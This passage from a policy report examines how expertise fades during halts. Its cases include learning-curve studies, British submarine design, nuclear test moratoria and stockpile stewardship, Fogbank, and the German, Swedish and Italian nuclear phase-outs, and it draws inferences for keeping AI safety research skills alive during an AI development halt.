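If the same two-to-one split applied to Lockheed's monthly loss of 4 per cent, about 2.7 percentage points would come from people leaving and 1.3 from people getting out of practice. A firm that kept everyone would then retain 85 per cent of its knowledge after a year instead of 61 per cent, and 45 per cent after five years instead of 9. These figures are very rough, because they apply a ratio from ambulance work to aircraft production. But they suggest that paying people to stay would help a lot in a long halt but wouldn't be enough,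 because more than half of the knowledge would still be lost within five years if nobody practised.

David and Brachet also note that experienced people are less valuable when technology changes quickly, because much of what they know is going out of date. AI has been changing very quickly, but a halt would keep knowledge of the frozen models current, so the field might lose more with each departure than it does now.

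### What individuals forget

The standard reference on how long people keep a skill they don't use is a 1998 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, by Winfred Arthur and colleagues. As *Forgetting* reports, it found that people lose more of a skill the longer they go without using it, and that they lose cognitive skills faster than physical ones. Safety research is almost entirely cognitive, so its skills would probably fade faster than physical ones if the work stopped.

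Cognitive tasks differ, though, in how easily people forget them. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study, notes that people may hardly forget how to ride a bicycle but may forget a good deal about operating a computer, because they have to remember a sequence of steps. Running a standard evaluation is mostly a sequence of steps. Researchers would probably forget it fairly soon, but they could write the steps down, so the loss would be easy to repair.

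The largest recent summary, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combined 1,344 results from 457 reports. People who stopped using a skill took about 6.5 months to lose half of what training had added if the test measured accuracy, and about 13 months if it measured speed. The summary covers only skills with a physical component, such as surgery or flying a drone. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) cites a study in which only 5 per cent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification.

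Those students had learned something once and then hardly used it. A researcher with ten years in the field knows the work far better, and studies of simple tasks may be a poor guide to how fast that researcher's skills would fade. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combined 111 results more relevant to workplaces. People lost a moderate amount on average, but the loss had no clear linear relationship with time without practice.

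Complex skills may last longer, perhaps because people process them more deeply as they learn. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, trained 81 students for five hours on a computer simulation of an oil rig disaster. The students worked alone or in teams of three to put out fires, rescue survivors and shut off valves. They came back after an average of 73 days. Teams that went straight into a group mission lost the most skill, while teams whose members first practised every part of the task in a solo mission did much better.

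A 10-minute simulator mission is very different from aligning an AI system, but the result suggests that safety teams might recover quickly after a halt if each member got some practice before they all had to work on a new model together. The year-long trial of safety researchers could also compare different kinds of refresher at little extra cost.

### British submarines before Astute

The factory studies measure hours per ship or aircraft. Designing something new is closer to what safety researchers do, and Britain had trouble designing submarines after the Cold War. It ordered the first Astute-class attack submarines in 1997, after a long gap without designing a new class. The workforce at Barrow-in-Furness, the only yard that built its nuclear submarines, fell from about 14,500 in 1990 to about 5,800 by 1995. Those figures include every trade, so they don't show how many designers left.

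HMS *Astute* entered service in 2010, five years late. By 2009 the first three *Astute*-class submarines were 57 months behind schedule and about £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, over budget.

Lost skill caused only part of the trouble. The Ministry of Defence had given its contractor more responsibility for the design while reducing its own ability to check the work. The yard was also using three-dimensional design software that was new to it, and both sides had expected a fairly modest development of an older class. An experienced team would have struggled with some of this too. But a good design team can also tell when a schedule is unrealistic, and a ministry with enough engineers of its own might have noticed the problems sooner. It is therefore hard to separate the effects of lost skill from those of bad management.

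In 2003 the British government and the contractor, BAE Systems, renegotiated the deal, and engineers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, helped to get the design back on track. Britain could borrow their expertise because the United States had kept designing submarines. If every country stopped training frontier models at the same time, there would be no outside group with recent experience to help when they resumed, except perhaps a covert project.

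The research organisation RAND later studied whether the US Navy should let its own submarine design teams shrink between classes and rebuild them when needed. In 2007 it advised against this and suggested either starting the next design early and stretching it out, or keeping more designers than the current work required.

Keeping a core team through a gap in production can be worth the cost because rebuilding from a smaller group takes longer. Suppose a project needs 270 designers, each experienced designer can train two newcomers at a time, and training takes three years. A shipyard that has kept 90 designers can reach 270 in three years. One that has kept only 10 needs nine years, growing first to 30, then to 90, then to 270. The larger core means paying 80 more salaries each year of the gap, but it saves six years of rebuilding. These numbers are invented, but the same logic would apply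 to safety teams unless AI systems could do much of the training.

### American crewed launches after the Shuttle

The United States went almost nine years without launching astronauts into orbit from its own soil, from the Space Shuttle's last flight in July 2011 until May 2020. The workforce at NASA's Kennedy Space Center in Florida fell from about 15,000 to fewer than 9,000. In the meantime, NASA bought seats on Russian Soyuz spacecraft. It spent nearly $4 billion on these seats in total, including some bought before the Shuttle retired.

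NASA hoped private companies would be carrying its astronauts by about 2015. Funding shortfalls caused part of the five-year delay. For 2012, for example, NASA asked Congress for $850 million for the programme and got $406 million. The companies also had to develop new spacecraft, and a SpaceX capsule exploded during a ground test in 2019.

SpaceX had never flown a person before it launched its first astronauts in 2020. Boeing had decades of involvement in crewed spaceflight but did not launch any astronauts until 2024. If lost skill had been the main problem, Boeing should have finished first. Its old expertise was not enough, and a newcomer could do without much of it.

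However, the United States had kept up most of the activities around crewed launches while it wasn't launching people. SpaceX had been flying cargo to the International Space Station since 2012 in an earlier version of its capsule, so it had years of practice at a job where a failure would not kill anyone. NASA's astronauts and mission controllers had kept working on the station throughout the gap, and NASA engineers reviewed the new spacecraft.

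The closest equivalent in AI would be a cap on training compute that still let teams train smaller models, so that they kept practising much of the same work at lower stakes. An outright ban on training, with safety staff moving to other jobs, would be closer to what happened at Barrow.

### Where safety research fits

Several features of safety work suggest that skills would fade slowly. Researchers keep their code, results and notes, and they can rerun old experiments, whereas a shipyard can't rebuild an old ship. They could also practise on frozen models, much as the operators of idle reactors practise on simulators. The work is complex, and many of the people doing it have years of experience rather than a week's training.

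Other features of safety work suggest that its skills would fade quickly. The field is small, so a few departures could remove most of what anyone knows about a particular method. Its people can easily find other work, and among the ambulance crews turnover did more damage than lack of practice. Records may also leave out something essential, as American weapons makers discovered when they tried to make the warhead material Fogbank again. And the loss might be hard to notice. When shipyard workers lose skills, the work takes more hours, but a tester who has lost some judgement may miss a fault and report that the model is safe. Forgetting can affect quality as well as cost. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* found that it affected the gains from quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer.

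How much practice people get may matter as much as how many of them stay. In the standard model, a firm that works at a steady pace ends up with a stock of knowledge proportional to that pace. If a halt cut useful practice to a quarter of its usual level, the stock would eventually fall to a quarter too. By Benkard's estimate for airliners, the same work would then take about 2.4 times as long. The loss would be uneven, because researchers would keep fixing known faults but get no practice preparing for stronger models.

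## What the nuclear test bans did to weapons expertise

American nuclear weapons designers have worked without a nuclear test since September 1992. They kept their laboratories, salaries and records, and lost only the experiments that had shown them whether they were right. Safety researchers in a well-funded halt would be in much the same position, because they could study existing models but couldn't check their conclusions on a stronger one. This comparison is an inference, since the sociologists and auditors who studied the weapons laboratories weren't writing about AI.

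### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design American warheads, had been through one halt before. In 1958 President Eisenhower agreed to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union would start talks on inspection. The halt lasted almost three years. Time's *The Atom* describes a frustrating period for the laboratories' specialists. They learned what they could from old test data and developed theories they had no way to check. Some drifted into other fields.

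An internal assessment from the first part of the moratorium reported that people were moving out of test work and that enthusiasm for planning hypothetical tests was falling. It attributed this to the intense testing of 1958 and the uncertainty that followed. In July 1959 Edward Teller, then Livermore's director, called the moratorium the most important factor in the laboratory's programme. His staff were busy turning existing designs into finished weapons but made little progress on new ideas.

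People who left test work could stay at their laboratory. Livermore was also studying fusion energy and peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, and in 1960 it began greatly expanding its computing to simulate tests. William Ogle, a test specialist at Los Alamos, moved easily to another nuclear programme and later helped run the tests that followed the moratorium. An employer with several kinds of related work can keep people whose main task has stopped, and some commenters expect AI companies to do this in a pause.

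The effect on judgement was more worrying. In a chapter of *Knowing Machines* first published with Graham Spinardi in 1995, MacKenzie (1996) reports what older staff remembered of those years. Without tests to check their computer programs against, people came to trust the programs more, especially once some senior colleagues had left. One recalled that they began "to lose touch with reality". They soon lost that confidence after testing resumed in September 1961. One underground test showed that designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected warheads, which cast doubt on many of the weapons then in service.

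These are memories from thirty years later, and the designers might have made the same mistake about ageing if testing had never stopped. But the pattern should worry anyone planning an AI halt. After almost three years without tests, the staff felt surer of themselves and had no sense that they were losing their skill, and only a test showed that they were wrong.

### What the generals asked for in 1963

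In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior military officers, feared that the treaty would make the country complacent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, they supported it on four conditions, which became known as the safeguards.

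| Safeguard | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Continue an aggressive programme of underground tests | Testing stopped in 1992 |
| Maintain modern laboratories that attract and retain scientists | Later versions of the safeguards kept it |
| Stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly | President Ford weakened it in 1976, and Congress barred spending on it in 1993 |
| Improve the monitoring of other countries' tests | Later versions kept it |

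The second safeguard called for facilities and programmes that would "attract, retain, and insure the continued application of our human scientific resources". President Kennedy promised in writing to meet all four safeguards. His letter helped win over the Republican leader in the Senate, which approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. In effect, the officers who doubted the treaty gave their support in exchange for a promise to preserve expertise. Sceptics of an AI halt could ask for a similar promise, but MIRI's draft agreement contains nothing comparable.

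The promise did not set a level of spending. The Joint Chiefs kept checking whether the government was honouring it, and their report for July 1975 to September 1976 rated support for the laboratories only marginally adequate. Staying ready to test in the atmosphere was expensive, and that readiness lapsed once underground tests had proved good enough. A safeguard that must be funded every year seems to need continued support from someone powerful.

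The laboratories also had ways to train their own recruits. The record of a 1963 U.S. congressional hearing includes a letter about a plan for the University of California to set up a school of applied science using Livermore's staff and equipment. The letter was written two months before the treaty, so the plan was not a response to it, but the school would have given the laboratory a supply of students who already knew its work.

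Weapons expertise held up well in the three decades after the 1963 treaty, mainly because designers kept running their central experiment, the nuclear test, underground. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its nuclear tests after the treaty. A cap on training compute would have a similarly mild effect only if researchers could learn as much from small training runs as designers learned from underground tests.

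### Stewardship without tests

Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on all nuclear tests in 1992, as the Cold War ended, and the United States has not tested since. In 1993 Congress created the Stockpile Stewardship Program, partly to preserve "the core intellectual and technical competencies of the United States in nuclear weapons". In the late 1990s the Energy Department expected to spend about $4.5 billion a year on the program for ten years.

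Much of the money went to substitutes for testing. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, describes the main ones in *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026). Scientists simulate nuclear explosions on supercomputers and check the simulations against data from old tests. They also use lasers and other machines to recreate some of the conditions inside a nuclear explosion, and run underground experiments that stop short of one.

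The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test* credits the same equipment with helping the laboratories recruit and train a new generation of weapons scientists. A young physicist who would never see a nuclear test could still work on some of the fastest computers in the world or, at Livermore, on a fusion laser that cost about $3.5 billion. During an AI halt, funders might have to offer safety researchers something similarly attractive, such as unusually deep access to frozen models and the computing power to study them.

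Weapons designers learn largely by apprenticeship. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, an astrophysicist named Guzik arrived as a doctoral student in 1987, learned from people who worked on tests and joined the staff in 1989, which made her part of the last generation with test experience. Los Alamos also runs a classified postgraduate course for new designers, but anyone hired after testing ended in 1992 has had to learn second-hand what a real test is like.

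After testing stops, the number of designers who can teach from test experience falls gradually to zero as they retire. Suppose that in 1992 there were 50 such designers, spread evenly between the ages of 30 and 65, and that all of them worked until 65. About 36 would have remained in 2002, 21 in 2012 and 7 in 2022, and the last would retire in 2027. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year AI halt would leave plenty of experienced people to teach newcomers, but a halt as long as MIRI's draft allows might leave none.

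The official view is that stewardship has worked. Each year the directors of the weapons laboratories tell the president whether they need a nuclear test, and so far none has asked for one. The National Academies noted that most of the recent reviews had judged the workforce to be of high quality, though the reviewers worried about its future and morale and about neglected older facilities.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because the main evidence that the experts have kept their judgement is their own opinion. Senior managers told the Institute for Advanced Study's writer that confidence in the weapons ultimately rests on the scientists' judgement. The scientists may well be right, and they have much better computers and experiments than their predecessors had in 1961. But it was a test that revealed the overconfidence of the first moratorium, and the United States has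 not tested since 1992, so similar overconfidence could not have been revealed that way.

### Whether a weapon can be uninvented

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that building a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as textbook physics, and that this knowledge is lost when the people who have it die, unless they pass it on. They therefore dispute the common view that the bomb cannot be uninvented. After a gap of about two generations, a country that wanted nuclear weapons would have to go through something like the original invention again. It might succeed, but it could not simply follow the old plans.

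Their main evidence is interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of the weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even computer programs of up to a million lines left out important physics, so someone had to judge when to believe the output. If the measured power of an explosion came within 25 per cent of the prediction, designers thought the prediction pretty good. A newcomer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One designer had tried to put the craft into a classified textbook and failed because, the designer said, "It's too dynamic".

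Very few people had this judgement. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the country in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the late-1980s figure at about seventy. Younger designers also relied on colleagues with test experience to check their results for mistakes. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore treat the judgement as held by a community. If they are right, an employer could keep most of its designers and still lose a good deal of it by breaking up the group.

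The early history of the bomb partly supports them. The first plan for Los Alamos, in 1942, provided for 43 scientists, assistants and secretaries, because the physicists thought they already understood the problem. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the first American bomb from a spy, and still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. However, they spent much of that time producing plutonium in a country devastated by war.

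Livermore is the most useful of these cases for AI. When it opened in 1952, its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but only a few had ever designed a weapon. Its first two tests failed so badly that one left its tower standing, partly because the laboratory had deliberately tried something new. It began to earn trust as a weapons designer only in 1956, even though it could find its mistakes by testing. A safety team that inherited complete records but hardly any veterans after a long halt might need years too.

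MacKenzie and Spinardi treat testimony from the weapons laboratories with caution, because the laboratories were fighting a permanent test ban at the time and people whose jobs depend on testing have a reason to insist that nothing can replace it. The same caution applies when AI developers say that safety research needs new models. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that a later generation would know that building a nuclear weapon was possible, could borrow skills from fields such as nuclear power, and might settle for a crude weapon.

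Some people want nuclear weapons expertise to be lost. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one of the processes that would make disarmament hard to reverse. Supporters of a long AI halt might similarly welcome the loss of skill in training frontier models. But training these models and making them safe require many of the same skills, so it would be difficult to lose one kind of expertise while keeping the other.

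### Three beginners at Livermore

The Nth Country Experiment, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, seems to count against the uninvention thesis. Livermore ran it from 1964 to 1967 to find out whether a country with no weapons experience could design a bomb. The laboratory hired three young physicists who knew nothing about bomb design and let them use only unclassified information. Its experts judged the resulting design credible.

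The three men never built anything, though, so they did not face the practical problems that had led Los Alamos to expand its staff. They also relied on experienced staff, who worked out the results of experiments the men described in writing. After a two-generation gap, nobody would have the experience to do this.

The experiment showed that novices can work out a plausible basic weapon design. Stewardship scientists have a different task, which is to decide whether a complicated weapon that has sat in storage for decades is still safe and would still work. AI safety researchers have a job more like theirs, because they must judge a particular system and may get no clear signal when they are wrong. If the comparison holds, newcomers could recover the ability to build powerful AI from published papers sooner than they could recover the ability to tell whether it was safe.

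### Fogbank

The best-known case of lost expertise in nuclear weapons work is Fogbank, a classified material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the weapons complex, needed more Fogbank, the Tennessee factory that had made it in the 1980s had kept few records of the process. Almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the original facilities.

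The agency saw the danger in 2000 and made a sensible plan to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and look for a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, the pilot plant's money went to other programmes, and the agency dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was sure it could do so again.

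In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came out in September 2008, a year late. The trouble cost $69 million:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Fixing Fogbank production | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute | $23 million |
| Keeping the warhead assembly plant ready while it waited | $24 million |

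The largest item was the cost of waiting, which included keeping the assembly technicians in practice. In total, the items added only 1 to 3 per cent to the cost of the programme, estimates of which varied between about $2 billion and $6 billion.

GAO blames management for most of this. The weapons agency knew what it had forgotten and had a plan for relearning it. The plant opened a year late, and the warhead was late by almost exactly the same amount. On this reading, Fogbank shows that an organisation can recover lost knowledge at modest cost if it allows enough time. The agency did recover the knowledge, and it finished refurbishing the W76 at the end of 2018.

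But bad management and forgetting are hard to separate here, because the managers were out of practice too. The new plant was the first manufacturing facility the Tennessee site had built in 30 years, and GAO notes that the lack of recent experience with construction and safety rules made problems more likely.

Los Alamos later explained that the original Fogbank process had worked partly because of an impurity in one of the ingredients. Modern purification removed the impurity, and the new batches failed. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded this or taught it to anyone. A safety method might likewise work on today's models because of an unnoticed quirk in their training, and then fail after a halt when developers train new models differently.

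### When the experts are right and nobody listens

The same audit describes a lesser-known case that may be more relevant to AI. The agency was also refurbishing the B61, a bomb carried by aircraft, on a tight schedule it had set itself. It assumed that computer modelling would get a component right and that the physical test would confirm it, so it left no time for a failure. Some tests failed, and the Air Force and independent reviewers at Livermore recommended delaying production and testing further, but the agency went ahead. It agreed to most of their recommendations only later, and planned to finish the extra tests after the bombs were back in service.

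This suggests fairly strongly that expertise survived the end of nuclear testing, since reviewers could still see that the evidence was too thin more than a decade after the last explosion. The weaknesses were that the agency put its schedule first and that the Air Force officer responsible for day-to-day oversight lacked the technical knowledge to warn of the problem early.

In 1993 Los Alamos gathered 22 of its leading current and former staff to discuss the future. One warned that there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons", especially their own designs. Another feared that people would approve new or modified weapons on very little data. Developers who had waited years to train a stronger model would face similar pressure to approve it when a halt ended. Keeping good evaluators through the halt would help only if they could refuse to approve a model.

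### Keeping designers in practice

By the late 1990s Congress was so worried about staffing that it appointed a commission under Henry Chiles, a retired admiral. The Chiles Commission reported in 1999 that the weapons workforce was ageing and that the laboratories and factories had to compete for recruits in a strong job market. It warned that the government could struggle to keep the weapons safe and reliable unless it quickly recruited and trained new people. It recommended making more use of former employees while they were still available to teach.

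The warning seems to have helped. In 2005 Congress's auditors found that the laboratories and factories were generally effective at recruiting and retaining people with critical skills. A community can apparently replace many of its members without running its central experiment if its employer has money, a clear purpose and a few years' notice.

Maintaining old warheads still gave designers little practice at designing new ones. Congress responded in 2015 by creating the Stockpile Responsiveness Program, in which staff practice all the skills needed from first concept to production and pass them on to younger colleagues. Designers can work through a new design even if the government never intends to deploy it. AI safety teams could hold similar drills. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) argues more broadly that the United States should remain able to develop new weapons, partly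 because it now keeps far fewer weapons.

The laboratories have since become busy again, and officials call this their busiest period in three decades. According to GAO, about 59,000 contract staff now work at the weapons sites, and the nuclear weapons agency has five warhead modernisation programmes under way. But when the agency drew up a 20-year plan for its science and engineering, it ranked 46 investments in facilities and did not fully assess what it would need to spend on people. Officials told GAO that they had a deadline for the information on facilities.

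Politics has also unsettled the workforce. The government dismissed about 300 of the agency's own employees in February 2025 and reinstated nearly all of them within days. In October it put about 1,400 on unpaid leave during a shutdown. These employees oversee the contractors and do not design weapons, but the B61 case shows that a lot can depend on their competence.

At the end of that month President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing its nuclear weapons, but his energy secretary soon explained that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. As of July 2026, GAO still described the moratorium as in force. After 34 years the country can apparently still say that it does not need to test, though it has not shown how well its younger designers would do if a test became necessary.

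### Where the comparison with AI fails

Weapons scientists maintain the restricted technology. The United States stopped testing its warheads but still wanted them, so it had a strong reason to pay the people who understood them. A government that had halted frontier AI might not have that reason. If it copied Stockpile Stewardship closely, it would pay capability researchers to stay ready to build stronger models, which would preserve expertise but also make the halt easier to break.

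The US weapons laboratories also had a wealthy government willing to fund them over the long term. Russian weapons scientists fared much worse in the 1990s, when their government could barely pay them. AI safety staff have no comparable funder, and much of their funding depends on the industry that a halt would restrict. There are so few of them that paying them all would cost far less than stockpile stewardship does, but no government has promised to do it.

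AI researchers would find it much easier than weapons scientists did to run repeated tests. The United States carried out about a thousand nuclear tests in 47 years. Each was expensive, ended almost instantly and destroyed nearby instruments. A safety team can run a frozen model thousands of times in an afternoon, and the model, unlike a warhead, does not corrode in storage.

After an AI halt, safety researchers would face a harder problem than weapons scientists do now. Stewardship has worked, as far as anyone can tell, because the laboratories stopped developing weapons with new, untested designs. Their scientists assess weapons much like those their predecessors exploded, and can check their conclusions against the results of those explosions. Safety researchers would have to judge a system more capable than any on record, a kind of judgement that weapons designers have mostly avoided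 since 1992.

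## What nuclear power phase-outs did to reactor safety expertise

The United States still wanted its warheads, but governments that phased out nuclear power no longer wanted their reactors. They still needed reactor safety specialists, because a closed reactor contains spent fuel and radioactive parts that take decades to remove. Someone would similarly have to keep existing AI models safe after a halt on frontier AI, because those models would still be in use.

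Germany, Sweden, Italy and Japan each stopped something different, and each case resembles a different AI restriction. The comparisons with AI are again inferences.

| Country | What stopped | What carried on | Nearest AI restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | All power reactors, between 2011 and 2023 | Dismantling, waste storage, fuel manufacture, research | A permanent end with years of notice |
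| Sweden | Preparing new reactors, from the 1980s to 2006 | Most existing reactors | A ban on stronger models while frozen ones stay in use |
| Italy | All power reactors, by 1990 | Dismantling, teaching, work on plants abroad | An open-ended halt in one country |
| Japan | All reactors after the 2011 accident, with 15 back by 2026 | Safety upgrades and training for restart | A pause of unknown length |

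### Germany

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors and scheduled the other nine to close by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to the *Report by the Government of the Federal Republic of Germany* (2025), which the nuclear safety ministry (BMUKN) published for an international review. Germany is now dismantling 33 reactors, including experimental ones.

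Some staff therefore had almost 12 years' notice, and most seem to have stayed. The ministry says turnover among trained specialists has been low so far, at both the authorities and the plant operators. The plants also kept running well. They could deliver an average of 77 per cent of their full output from 2007 to 2010 and 92 per cent from 2019 to 2022. Closing the oldest plants first probably explains some of that rise, but crews who knew their plant was closing evidently kept doing their jobs.

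The closing dates did reduce one kind of safety work. German law requires a full safety review of each plant every ten years, unless the operator promises to close it within three years of the review's due date. The operators of the last three reactors used this exemption, so the last full reviews were in 2009, 14 years before the plants closed. The authorities had also let operators skip some inspections, which they had to carry out when the government extended the deadline. An AI developer that expected a halt might cut back on testing a model it planned to withdraw.

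Operators now dismantle the plants and pay for the work, according to KernD, the German nuclear industry's association. Ministries in the German states supervise them, with help from technical inspection companies whose long-term contracts require them to keep qualified staff. Supervising one plant takes the work of 30 to 40 people a year, including these outside experts. At that rate, Germany's 17 reactors would have needed 510 to 680 people in early 2011.

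The authorities have found it harder to replace staff than to keep them. Many experienced regulators have retired or soon will. A civil-service job for life attracts graduates, but the authorities often have to hire people with no relevant nuclear knowledge and allow three years to train them.

In August 2020, before the last plants closed, the German cabinet adopted a plan for keeping nuclear safety expertise. Ministries first surveyed how many specialists the authorities, operators and universities would need. BMUKN's *Strategy for Competence Building and the Development of Future Talent* describes the plan, which covers teaching, research, careers and the handover of knowledge from people who leave. BMUKN also has about €65 million a year for research and related work on nuclear safety and radiation protection, and some of its funding goes to doctoral posts and groups led by young researchers.

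International reviewers have given the strategy mixed support. In March 2023, other countries reviewing Germany under the Convention on Nuclear Safety asked it to establish a long-term plan for maintaining expertise, and the ministry pointed to the existing strategy in response. Seven months later, a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted the strategy as progress.

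Germany also wants to judge the safety of reactors in neighbouring countries. KernD's *Politics & Society* warned in 2018 that a country with no operating experience could lose its say in such assessments. An industry article, World Nuclear News' *Preserving and developing Germany's nuclear expertise*, argues that expertise develops only while people use it, which after the phase-out would largely mean working on exports. Both sources had an interest in defending those exports, which included fuel from plants the safety ministry wanted to close. The phase-out had exempted Germany's fuel factory and uranium enrichment plant. The ministry, then called BMU, objected that old reactors near the border were running on German fuel (BMU, 2021), but the rest of the government did not give its proposal enough support.

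A country that halted frontier AI development on its own would face the same choice. Its specialists could stay in practice by working on foreign models, but that work might help the foreign developers the country wanted to slow down.

Germany's phase-out is an encouraging precedent for a timed halt, because people with secure jobs and useful work mostly stayed for more than a decade. Newcomers to Germany's regulators now arrive without the relevant background, and an open-ended halt would run into the same problem.

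### Sweden

Sweden's policy was closer to a freeze on new AI models, because Sweden kept most of its reactors running but made it illegal to prepare for new ones. In a 1980 referendum, every option on the ballot included an eventual phase-out (Casimir Pulaski Foundation, 2026). Parliament added the ban on preparing for new reactors after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and critics called it the "thought prohibition clause".

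Accounts differ on what the ban covered. *Svensk kärnenergi*, a legal history published by Sweden's radiation safety authority, says that legislation stopped the government from licensing new reactors and made preparations for them a crime. *Universitetsläraren*, a magazine for university teachers, describes the clause as a ban on research aimed at building new reactors. A cautious researcher might have avoided any topic that looked like a first step towards a new design, even if the law allowed it. The research ban in MIRI's draft agreement could have the same effect on work on alignment methods that also make models more capable.

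Many people worried at the time that discouraging nuclear research would make the existing reactors less safe. The physicist František Janouch later wrote that nobody could explain why a free and technologically advanced country should forbid its engineers to do research in an advanced field. Parliament repealed the clause in 2006. According to Universitetsläraren, critics still blame it for dismantling much of Sweden's nuclear expertise, but the magazine does not report how many staff or students were lost.

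Sophie Grape, a physicist at Uppsala University, recalls that in 2009 the Swedish Research Council awarded its first grants for nuclear technology in 30 years. If that is right, the grants stopped in about 1979, several years before the ban, and resumed three years after its repeal, so the ban can't have caused the whole gap. Public opinion had turned against nuclear power in the mid-1970s, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States increased the opposition. Funders seem to have responded more to the political mood than to the law.

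Students also responded to public attitudes towards nuclear power. Applications to Swedish nuclear programmes fell drastically after the Fukushima accident, although the research ban had ended five years earlier. They have since recovered, partly because of interest in nuclear power as a way to address climate change.

Sweden needed reactor operators and inspectors throughout its phase-out. Two reactors at Barsebäck closed in 1999 and 2005, and others followed until 2020, but World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden* reports that six still produce about 30 per cent of the country's electricity. Plant owners therefore had a commercial reason to keep paying people who understood existing reactors, but much less reason to pay anyone who could judge a new design. The government now wants the equivalent of ten new reactors by 2045, and each will need a safety assessment.

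A halt that froze existing models could divide AI expertise in the same way. Companies would still need people to secure the models they were selling, but might not pay anyone to prepare for stronger ones. The Swedish grants also suggest that funding may not return as soon as a restriction ends. A three-year delay would matter little after a twenty-year ban, but it would be six times as long as a six-month pause.

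### Italy

Italy gave up nuclear power after a referendum in November 1987. One of its four power reactors had closed in 1982, and the other three closed between 1987 and 1990, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy*. Italy has not run a power reactor in the 36 years since.

The best evidence on newcomers is in Panella's *Recent experiments in nuclear engineering education in Italy* (2016). Italian universities produced about 250 nuclear engineering graduates a year at the peak in the early 1980s. The number later fell below 100, and was about 100 in the mid-2010s. By then 64 academics at six universities taught the subject, and their number was falling as people retired.

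After the referendum, the universities survived partly by giving more weight to subjects other industries could use, such as heat transfer, reliability and risk analysis. They also strengthened teaching on radiation protection and fusion, and built closer links with universities abroad. Panella says graduates rarely had trouble finding work, and could get jobs in aerospace or chemicals as well as nuclear engineering. Students could therefore take the degree without needing the policy to be reversed to have a career, but many presumably used it to work in other fields.

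In Italy, enrolment is a poor measure of the effects of political shocks. Master's enrolment stayed roughly constant after the Fukushima accident and a second referendum, both in 2011, in which more than 94 per cent of voters rejected a return to nuclear power. By then students had never known an Italian nuclear industry, so they may have had little reason to be disappointed.

Panella estimates that it takes more than five years to train an engineer and more than ten to train a good university teacher. A country that had lost all its teachers would therefore wait about 15 years for its first home-trained engineers. An open-ended AI halt would be much easier to reverse if a few university groups kept teaching safety throughout, even to small classes.

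Italy's nuclear regulator has fared worse than the country's universities. Responsibility for nuclear safety passed from an energy research agency to three environmental bodies in turn, and then to the present inspectorate, ISIN. ISPRA (2026), the last of the environmental bodies, says its nuclear staff and their skills also moved to ISIN. Moving the staff together probably preserved some knowledge that would have been scattered if they had taken separate jobs.

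But the inspectorate is small. The law gives ISIN 90 posts, 60 of them technical. ISIN's *Relazione al Governo e al Parlamento sulle attività svolte* (2026), its annual report to the government and parliament, says that it has 79 staff, including five on loan to other public bodies. Their average age has fallen to 49 since ISIN began hiring to fill what it called a "historic" gap (ISIN 2023). ISIN says its staff are barely sufficient for their present work, which does not include supervising new reactors. By the German standard of 30 to 40 people per plant, even 60 technical staff could supervise only one or two plants, and only if they gave up their present work.

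Dismantling Italy's nuclear plants has provided steady work because it has taken far longer than planned. The government set a deadline of 2020 and then moved it to 2024. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Four Decades after Chernobyl, a Generational Divide Reshapes Italy's Nuclear Debate* reports that workers were still taking apart the Latina plant south of Rome in 2026.

Italian companies also kept some skills by working abroad. The parliamentary inquiry *Indagine conoscitiva sul ruolo dell'energia nucleare nella transizione energetica* (Camera dei deputati, 2025) started from the premise that work on foreign plants had helped maintain the country's nuclear industry. During an earlier attempt to return to nuclear power, the utility Enel took a 12.5 per cent share in a French reactor project, partly to rebuild its expertise. Enel withdrew in 2012, after the second referendum and a large rise in the project's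 cost. Under a worldwide AI halt, companies could not keep their skills by working abroad.

In September 2026 the Italian Senate voted 81 to 51 to give final approval to a law that opens the way to new reactors. The law does not authorise any particular plant, and the government has 12 months to write the detailed rules, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026). World Nuclear Association's *Italy* says the country has significant engineering, research, decommissioning and regulatory expertise, but rates its institutions and infrastructure as poorly prepared. Because so much time has passed, it classes Italy as a "Candidate" rather than a country returning to nuclear power.

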